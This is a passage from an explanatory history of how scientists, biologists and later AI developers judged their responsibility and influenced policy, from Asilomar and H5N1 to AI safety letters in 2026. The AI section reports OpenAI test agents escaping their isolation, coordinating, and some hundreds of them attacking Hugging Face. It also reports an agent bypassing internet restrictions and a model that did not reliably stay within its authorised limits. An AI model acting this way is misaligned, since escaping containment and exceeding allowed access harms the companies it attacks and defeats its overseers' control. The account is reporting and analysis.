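| Fallout research and Pauling's petition, 1957–1963 | Public pressure | Heard; effect on the decision unproven | The Cuban missile crisis made both leaders want a treaty |
| Eisenhower's advisers and the Geneva experts, 1958 | Official advice | Decision: talks and a pause in testing | Eisenhower already leaned towards a ban |
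| Dispute over underground tests, 1959–1963 | Official advice | Decision: the treaty left out underground tests | The two governments distrusted each other too much to accept inspections |
| Meselson and biological weapons, 1969–1970 | Private papers for Kissinger | Heard; probably some effect on the decision | The military doubted that the weapons were useful |
| Missile defence in the United States, 1967–1972 | Private advice, then articles and testimony | Decision in Congress; uncertain for Nixon | Suburban protests, and Nixon's wish for a deal before the election |
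| Pugwash and the Soviet position, 1964–1972 | Private meetings between scientists | Heard; effect on the decision about as likely as not, at best | Soviet leaders thought missile defence wouldn't work and wanted an agreement |
| American Physical Society study, 1987 | Published technical report | Heard | The budget deficit and a Democratic Congress |
| Sakharov's advice on SDI, 1987 | Public forum in Moscow | Heard; effect on the decision uncertain | Other advisers and a weak economy were pushing Gorbachev the same way |
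| Velikhov and test monitoring, 1985–1986 | Access to Gorbachev and American partners | Option, and probably decision in Moscow | Gorbachev already wanted to prove that he had stopped testing |

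## Biologists governing their own dangerous research

Scientists who wanted arms control had to persuade governments, because governments owned the weapons. In much of biology, researchers run the dangerous experiments themselves, often in university laboratories, so they can make rules for one another without first persuading a government. Many biologists see their profession as a responsible community that can be trusted to do this. This self-image goes with the practice of self-governance, in which scientists decide which experiments are too risky, set precautions and hold colleagues to them, with little compulsion from the state.

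Self-governing scientists differ from scientific isolationists because they accept that they must think about the harm their work could do. They claim only to be the best people to deal with it. For that to be true, they have to notice dangers in time, restrain colleagues who disagree, and take up the questions that matter to people outside the field. Critics think biologists failed to do the last of these in 1975.

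### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

By 1974 many laboratories could join DNA from different organisms. That July, Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but scientists observed the pause until about 150 people met at Asilomar the following February to decide what should replace it.

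The organisers invited mostly molecular biologists, from the United States and about a dozen other countries, and a few lawyers and journalists. Hardly anyone there could speak for the technicians and cleaners who would probably have been hurt first in an accident. Activists from Science for the People complained about this in an open letter and argued that scientists should not be the only ones regulating their work.

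David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by saying it would not discuss using the new technique in weapons or to alter human genes. Berg later said that the omission was deliberate, partly because there was so little time. Weapons were a less remote concern than they may have seemed, since the Soviet Union was then starting to bring molecular biology into its secret weapons programme. Discussing weapons at the meeting would hardly have stopped that work, but it might have led biologists to think about the problem sooner.

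That left laboratory accidents, which the participants did know more about than most people. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, using physical barriers such as sealed cabinets and biological ones such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They wanted the most dangerous experiments to stay on hold. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this scheme and made them compulsory for the researchers it funded.

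This is therefore one of the clearest cases in this history of scientists changing a government decision. Few officials had thought about recombinant DNA before the biologists raised it, and the rules followed the biologists' own plan. During the pause, the biologists also gave up experiments that could have made their names. Supporters add that nobody is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA made under the guidelines, but if the danger was always small, there would have been no epidemic without the guidelines either.

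In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that the narrow agenda was a political choice. The organisers treated genetic engineering as a matter of laboratory safety, which made it a problem that biologists could solve and let them keep control of their field. They then used that control to loosen the rules. Biologists lobbied against several bills in Congress that would have made the guidelines law, and none passed. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, just as companies were becoming interested in the technique. Wright thinks the evidence of safety was thinner than Congress and the public were led to believe.

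Relaxing the rules may still have been right, since people ought to change their minds when they find that a danger is smaller than they feared. But the biologists were judging evidence about restrictions on themselves, and their conclusion would have been easier to trust if it had come from people with nothing to gain.

In *Remembering the Future* (2015), the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut argues that scientists retell the Asilomar meeting as proof that researchers see dangers first while the law and the public lag behind. Scientists then decide how to handle the risks and which possible futures deserve public debate, and everyone else waits to hear from them.

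What happened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, supports him. In 1976 the city council halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents who had no stake in the research. The board heard both sides for months and recommended allowing the work with a few extra precautions, and the council adopted its recommendation. One city can't show that the public always judges well, but these residents reached a sensible answer without scientific careers.

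### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The American government had helped pay for both projects, but the serious argument about whether to publish the results started only when the work was finished. Tolland would have been in the same position with her list of mutations.

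The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts who advise the American government, recommended in December that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Neither the board nor the government could force the journals to comply. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced the 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year. The next month the World Health Organization convened 22 people, mostly flu researchers, who favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce that outcome. Both papers came out in full within months.

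Only the Dutch government used legal force. As Engel-Glatter and Ienca note in *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, it made Fouchier's paper subject to a law on exporting materials for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. No government had used that law to control a scientific paper before, and both weapons experts and scientists called it unworkable.

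Both sides in the dispute spoke of duty. Kawaoka wrote in *Nature* that it would be irresponsible not to study how the virus might change, since it could change on its own in the wild. When the flu researchers ended their pause in January 2013, they said that those with approved laboratories and funding had a public health responsibility to resume. The board members who wanted to hold back details thought their duty was to prevent someone from starting a pandemic on purpose. Scientists on both sides cared about pandemics out of a strong sense of responsibility, but they couldn't use it to judge whether this paper made one more likely.

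The year's pause delayed new experiments and gave governments time to act, which is more than most of the physicists' appeals achieved. The researchers also decided when it ended. The changes in government policy lasted longer. In 2012 the United States began to require its agencies to look for dual-use risks in the research they funded, and in 2013 it added a special review for proposals on H5N1. Officials could now consider whether an experiment was worth doing before it began, as well as whether its results should be published.

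### From voluntary pauses to government orders

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories in the United States had a series of accidents. Staff at one laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. Scientists then formed rival groups. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail experiments that create new pandemic strains until the risks had been properly assessed, and suggested a modern version of the Asilomar conference. Scientists for Science replied that researchers could do such work safely and that it was necessary for public health.

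That October, the White House paused new federal funding for studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air, and asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Supporters of the work warned that this would slow preparations for a pandemic. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review of the riskiest proposals by federal experts outside the funding agency. Only a handful of projects went through that review in its first years, perhaps because few were dangerous enough or because the funding agency decided which ones to send.

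Scientists on both sides influenced this decision, and those who wanted a pause gave officials respectable reasons for one. But the accidents are a strong alternative explanation for its timing. The flu researchers had resumed their work in 2013, and virologists as a group had not agreed to stop again.

President Trump went further on 5 May 2025, the day before a broader Biden administration policy was due to take effect. His executive order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, until a replacement policy was ready. It also ended such funding in countries like China and Iran. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life science grants for up to five years. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy, but the September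 deadline passed without one. Researchers had to work out for themselves, or ask an official, whether the order covered their experiments.

When a community governs itself, its members can at least say what the rules are. But biologists had argued about these experiments since 2011 without agreeing on a limit, so a government that thought the experiments were dangerous had little reason to keep waiting.

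### What life scientists want

The fullest evidence on how ordinary biologists see their responsibility comes from a survey that the National Research Council published in 2009 with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). According to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, the researchers invited 10,000 life scientists in the AAAS, of whom 1,570 (15.7 per cent) completed the questionnaire and others answered only part of it.

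The respondents preferred taking responsibility themselves to being supervised. Almost 90 per cent thought the scientist in charge of a project should be the first to assess its risks, and 82 per cent wanted scientific societies to have codes of conduct for dual-use research. Only 26 per cent thought such research needed more federal oversight, while 46 per cent disagreed. Fewer than 40 per cent wanted scientists to take an oath like a doctor's.

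The scientists surveyed favoured codes of conduct but knew little about them. Two-thirds couldn't say whether any society they belonged to had a code that dealt with dual-use research. Of those who named a society with one, 85 named the AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members. If members don't know whether their society has a code, it probably isn't restraining many of them. More than two-thirds also didn't know whether journals in their field checked papers for dangerous content.

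Their answers about behaviour were more encouraging. Of the 1,744 scientists who answered the question, 260, or 15 per cent, said they had changed how they worked because somebody might misuse their research. Some had dropped a project or avoided a collaborator, but the most common change was to talk less about their research, which 9 per cent had done. Among those who considered their own work dual-use, 38 per cent had changed something.

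The low response rate makes the 15 per cent unreliable, because scientists who worry about misuse were more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. But even if nobody who failed to reply had changed anything, the 260 who reported changes would be 2.6 per cent of the 10,000 surveyed, far more than specialists expected. In an informal poll of 59 people at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest, 73 per cent guessed that fewer than ten scientists in the United States had taken such steps.

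The survey relied on scientists' own accounts, and they may have remembered ordinary decisions as conscientious ones. Journals' records suggest less restraint. The American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for its journals. Editors had four modified, and two more went unpublished because their authors wouldn't give their full methods. Either very few papers were dangerous, or the screening rarely caught the dangerous ones.

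Later evidence is thinner. After the H5N1 dispute, Engel-Glatter interviewed 19 scientists who worked on microbes, viruses or cells in Switzerland. All knew about the debate, which hadn't been true in earlier studies, yet almost none had considered that someone might deliberately misuse their own research. Most accepted some regulation, preferably by scientific bodies. One doubted that a university would sack a professor who might win a Nobel Prize. Another welcomed questions from a funder about ethics as "a way to return the responsibility to me". Engel-Glatter and Ienca chose the scientists for variety and don't claim that the sample represents the profession.

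Scientists may also be less hostile to government rules once they have worked under them. In a separate survey described by the National Academies, the law professor Victoria Sutton questioned researchers at federally funded biodefence centres. Of the 201 who replied, 93 per cent agreed that the government should regulate the most dangerous microbes and toxins, though many found the existing rules a burden.

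The Swiss interviews point to a more basic weakness, which is that people can't restrain themselves from a misuse they have never thought of. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of researchers at a drug company who had spent years building software to predict which molecules are toxic. They tried using it to find toxic molecules only after a security conference invited them to speak, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 that were probably lethal. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote. Sam Weiss Evans, who wrote the essay, concludes that governments rely too much on good intentions and lists of known dangers. He wants security specialists and social scientists to join the work from the start. This would have helped the drug company, but his claim that all research is dual-use doesn't help a funder decide where to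 begin.

### The unilateralist's curse

Self-governance could go wrong even if every biologist were as careful and well-informed as the profession's self-image implies. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why. The curse is that when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, so harmful acts happen too often.

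Say that publishing a certain result would do net harm of one unit. Each scientist estimates its value separately, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one unit. A scientist publishes if her estimate comes out above zero, so she has to err by more than one unit in the optimistic direction. The chance of that is 16 per cent. If *N* scientists have the result, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is

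1 − 0.84^*N*

This gives 58 per cent for five scientists and 82 per cent for ten. None of them is selfish or biased, and their estimates are correct on average.

Physicists faced a similar problem in early 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to keep quiet about experiments that bore on a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published its results, and others then saw little point in holding back. Joliot-Curie may have been right that the facts would soon come out anyway, but one laboratory's judgment was enough to end the attempt.

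Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. The obvious one is for the scientists to share their evidence and talk before anybody acts. This often helps, but they may still disagree, and sometimes the evidence itself shouldn't spread. The respondents who talked less about their work for fear of misuse faced this problem. By saying less, they kept their results from terrorists, but also from colleagues who might have told them they were wrong.

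A scientist who can't consult anyone can still allow for the curse. If she wants to publish something that others have withheld, her estimate of the benefits is probably the highest in the group, and the highest estimate is usually too high. She should publish only if she estimates the benefits to be well above zero. For four scientists, and projects as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold for her estimate is about one unit. In the example, this threshold cuts the chance that any of the four publishes the harmful result from 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

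Bostrom and colleagues also propose that a scientist keep her own opinion but let the group decide what to do. She could follow an existing law or custom, or accept a majority vote. If no vote is possible, she could imagine one and act on the likely result. They see the moratorium before Asilomar as a success for this approach, because biologists agreed to wait for a joint decision.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. The table uses the same assumptions for five scientists and compares a result that would do one unit of harm with one that would do one unit of good.

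| Rule | Chance of publishing the harmful result | Chance of suppressing the useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | Under 0.1% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | Under 0.1% | 58% |

The last row shows the harm of too much deference. If every colleague has a veto, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group suppresses useful results as often as it would otherwise have released harmful ones. Suppressing a discovery that could help stop an epidemic might also lead to deaths.

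The 3 per cent figure for majority voting holds only if the scientists' errors are independent. Suppose that all five also overrate the benefits by one unit, perhaps because their careers depend on the research. Each then has an even chance of favouring publication, and so does the majority. This risk of shared bias is the best argument for including outsiders. In the H5N1 case, the meeting at which flu researchers were the majority favoured publishing in full after a delay, while the board, with its wider range of experts, at first wanted to leave the details out. The flu researchers may have been right, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

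Bostrom and colleagues are unsure who should vote. If only people who can do the experiment take part, the group leaves out anyone who thought it a bad idea and never learned how, as well as the millions of people whom a new virus might infect. Bostrom and colleagues mention both problems without resolving them, though these were much of the reason Hurlbut and the activists of 1975 objected to scientists deciding by themselves.

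Their principle also seems to count against dissenters. Daniel Ellsberg, who had helped to exaggerate the missile gap, later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they shouldn't be leaked. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity, because many advances came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. But they reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that people used to be too deferential for other reasons, so some extra boldness did good. An online critic cited the concession in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*.

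Ellsberg's case also differs from the model, which assumes that everyone is acting for the common good. Officials who had managed a failing war had other reasons to keep it secret. A scientist should give her colleagues' silence much less weight if they would lose money or their reputations by speaking. Tolland could report her faulty air filters without a vote, even if everyone in the laboratory wanted her to keep quiet. But she should be slow to publish her list of mutations when other virologists who have nothing to gain from secrecy are holding theirs back. She can also report the filters only to a safety inspector, but she could not take back a published list.

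### Mirror life

The molecules of living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one or is likely to for at least ten years. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread irreversibly. They said no one should create them.

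Some of the people who signed had wanted to make such bacteria themselves. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the group began as sceptics, and the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that their own analysis persuaded them. Their warning is more credible because some of them were arguing against their own ambitions. They also dealt with the curse fairly well. The group included immunologists, ecologists and security specialists as well as people who build cells, and two members wrote in Think Global Health that it included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

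Adamala and colleagues asked for outside controls on their own field. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that governments consider new laws and monitor sales of some ingredients. They wanted no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Unlike the organisers of Asilomar, they considered deliberate misuse from the start, and they invited the public to join the discussion.

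Biologists had taken a long time to reach this position. Ireland (2026) points out in *Danger in the mirror* that scientists had raised the danger in *Science* in 1992. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

Several American funders have since said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement against creating it unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

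Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, which presents the episode as an example to AI companies, overstates the warning's effect when it claims that the scientists "managed to halt progress" in the field. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, but some of them had given up that goal before they published the warning, and work on larger mirror molecules continues. The warning reached funders and changed what some of them say they will support. Whether it prevented any experiments is unknown, and will be for years.

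By February 2026 no major scientific body had put a moratorium in place. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland he was disappointed, because he thought a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life was a simple thing to ask. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe said many scientists and officials initially thought self-regulation might be enough. After her team took them through scenarios in which the technology spread or political tensions grew, many decided the existing rules were not sufficient. This is modest evidence, because people who run scenarios choose what goes into them, but it suggests that some of the confidence in self-regulation came from not having thought about less cooperative people.

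Governments have also been slow. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which kinds of research to restrict and which only to monitor. Almost two years after the warning, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still explains to officials what mirror life is.

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, one of the scientists behind the warning, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" about this. Scientists agree much less about the steps that would lead to a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins. It could make some drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. Mirror bacteria were at least ten years away when biologists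 gave them up, but some would have to give up work they could do much sooner if they also gave up mirror ribosomes.

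## AI developers' view of their responsibility and its effect on policy

AI developers are warning about systems that they already sell, whereas mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Some of the most prominent warnings of 2026 came from the heads of AI companies. These executives are asking governments to restrain projects that the executives control, which makes their motives harder to read than those of Franck and Szilard, who in 1945 asked officials to restrain a project that the officials controlled.

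### How AI researchers describe their duties

Most AI researchers seem to accept that the dangers of AI are partly their concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Far fewer knew the research on those risks, and only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as not being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. The sample was small, and experts could easily agree that researchers should be "concerned" because the word doesn't commit them to act.

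The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,013 American experts, whom Pew found through AI conferences. About 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. The gap may exist because company researchers know more about the precautions, because their jobs have made them more trusting, or because distrustful people avoid such jobs. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

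*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, as well as millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of four difficulties the professionals faced was deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society. They dealt with it by using "frames", ready-made ways of interpreting a situation. Some thought of an AI system as a passive tool and others as something closer to a mind. This difference could affect a person's sense of duty, since the user of a tool usually answers for what it does. The main moral disagreement was over whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Anthis and colleagues wanted to identify frames, not count the people who held them, so the interviews don't show which view was more common.

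Some employees have claimed a more specific duty. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, quoted in The Hill, saying that without effective government oversight they were "among the few people who can hold [these companies] accountable to the public". Szilard made the same argument in 1945, that people who alone know about a danger must speak for those who don't. The signers, six of whom stayed anonymous, also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

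The heads of the companies describe a different duty, to build AI carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls asking himself years ago "whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He fits the earlier definition of a protector, although he now says that building responsibly also requires building more slowly.

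### The Manhattan Project comparison

People in AI often compare their work to the Manhattan Project, and they don't always mean it as a warning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has paraphrased Oppenheimer to explain why technology gets built.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen used the comparison more carefully in a talk to people working on AI, before a screening of the film *Oppenheimer*. He sketched four types of Manhattan Project scientist, which he called caricatures. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, and Nielsen thinks they cared deeply about doing right and made a terrible mistake. Joseph Rotblat left the project. Robert Wilson joined on principle, because he had thought hard about Nazi Germany,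 but stayed after Germany surrendered and regretted it. Oppenheimer combined a real fear of the Nazis with personal ambition.

These types are useful because they separate good motives from good judgement. An AI researcher might leak a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because she thought no company should control it. She could be as sincere as Fuchs and do as much damage. Nielsen is less convincing about Rotblat. He argues that Rotblat's decision to leave, which Rotblat didn't expect to affect the bomb, eventually led to the Pugwash conferences. But Szilard became a campaigner without leaving.

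Nielsen described meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. Nielsen asked why anyone who believed that would work there. The person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This may have been a joke or a way to end an awkward conversation at a party, and the person could surely have afforded a house in another job.

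The comparison between AI researchers and Manhattan Project physicists explains individual choices better than it shows what governments should do. The Manhattan Project belonged to the government, so a physicist who wanted to change it had to persuade officials. An AI researcher has to persuade an executive first, and a rival company can then undo whatever she achieves. Nobody at Los Alamos stood to get rich from the bomb, but an AI researcher may own shares in her company, so her savings depend on the success of the technology she is worried about.

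AI also differs from the atomic bomb in having customers. Millions of people use AI models for ordinary work, so they would lose something in a slowdown, and their payments help fund the next model. The physicists who built the bomb had joined the project to defeat Germany, and after Germany's defeat they could at least have asked whether to continue. A company whose purpose is to build better AI never reaches a similar point where its goal has been met.

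In 1945, a few officials were deciding whether to use one weapon in one war. AI companies release new models every few months, and a model can do harm during testing, before anyone has decided to use it. The arguments of 2026 were therefore mostly about how fast development should go and who should check it. The nuclear test ban is a better comparison, because governments also had to agree on limits for something both sides kept doing and on how to detect cheating.

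### Military work since Project Maven

Some AI researchers work on literal weapons, and employees have objected to such work since 2018. That year, Google staff learned that their company was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone footage with AI. Several thousand signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

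Employee protest is by far the best explanation for Google's decision to give up the Pentagon's drone work, since the company had wanted it. But the Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest probably had little effect on the drones. The employees had changed only one company's decision, which the company could later reverse, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise not to develop AI for weapons from its principles.

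Later protests achieved less. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a contract to supply the army with augmented-reality headsets, and its chief executive said the company would not withhold technology from democratically elected governments. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with Israel.

In the main dispute of 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The company itself refused, and the department declared it a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. Employees of both companies accused the department of trying to divide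 the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

The employees' letter was a sensible response to the argument that if one company refused the contract, a rival would take it. Any of the companies could use that argument, and the letter was meant to make the outcome less likely. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement kept similar limits. If so, the employees may have helped to preserve them, but OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason not to look less principled than Anthropic.

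### The Hugging Face attack and the employee letter

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

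On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026), and 1,224 by the next. The signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). They wanted the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for a deliberate industry-wide slowdown. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

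The frontier lab employees' open letter made a milder request than some headlines suggested. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called it the most important open letter in years but pointed out that the signers wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, not start one. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

Signing the letter was therefore much safer than signing Szilard's petition. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, perhaps because some worked for companies that had not endorsed the letter.

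The government heard this view, but not only from the letter. Altman said he had already discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. The closest thing to a result was a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September. A hotline can help governments cooperate, but it can't slow AI development, and the Hugging Face attack had given both governments a reason to want one regardless of the letter. The letter therefore gets the lowest grade, "heard", unless documents emerge showing that it had more influence.

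### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of failing to act responsibly in their race against each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

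Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The timing is good evidence that he is sincere, since an employee who wanted both the money and the attention could have waited until November. It isn't evidence that he is right about the danger, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

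Unlike Rotblat, who had to leave quietly, Coxon could publicly explain why he was leaving, a difference that matters for influence. Fortune (2026) counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023, and the earlier ones had attracted far less attention. Coxon's similar message probably spread further in September because the public had just spent a month hearing about AI agents that hacked real companies.

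There is no sign that Coxon gave officials a new option, but he did reach the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Coxon with making safety a mainstream concern. Amodei's essay came out four days later. That concern may have helped the essay's reception, but Amodei gave two other reasons for writing it.

### Amodei's essay and the answers to it

The first reason *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave for pacing the frontier was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was right to present this as a worry rather than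 a finding, since nobody can yet test it.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time, so he thought slowing down to study them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable, but someone who already expected the present trouble in 2023 could reply that companies and governments would have used the time to prepare.

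He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Altman agreed that the industry had to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. In July, he had proposed a body to test the most capable models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one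 of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported.

Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. His suggestion partly conflicts with the essay, because Amodei's main fear was that AI would speed up AI research inside the companies, which can happen without any public release. The Hugging Face attack also took place during a test.

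President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. Alberto compared the frightened builders and confident governments to Oppenheimer and Truman. The president already wanted the technology, as in 1949, and China had little reason to trust an American company that also supports limiting exports to China.

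On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

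The essay's best-supported effect was on OpenAI, which almost immediately promised to match Anthropic's evaluators, though Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the pace of development for weeks. That was a company's decision, but the essay may also have given the White House an option, since it included outside checks before the accord did. The accord contains nothing resembling a limit on the rate of progress, however. The government accepted the part of the plan that didn't require anyone to slow down, and it may have seen a voluntary agreement as an alternative to a law.

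### The companies' own pauses

Company decisions changed more than government policy did. OpenAI paused some training in August after the Hugging Face attack. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, by late November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

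On 30 November, Amodei published his sequel. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour follows the developers' intentions). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had caused the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would wait longer if the improvements were insufficient in January. Smaller research projects continued.

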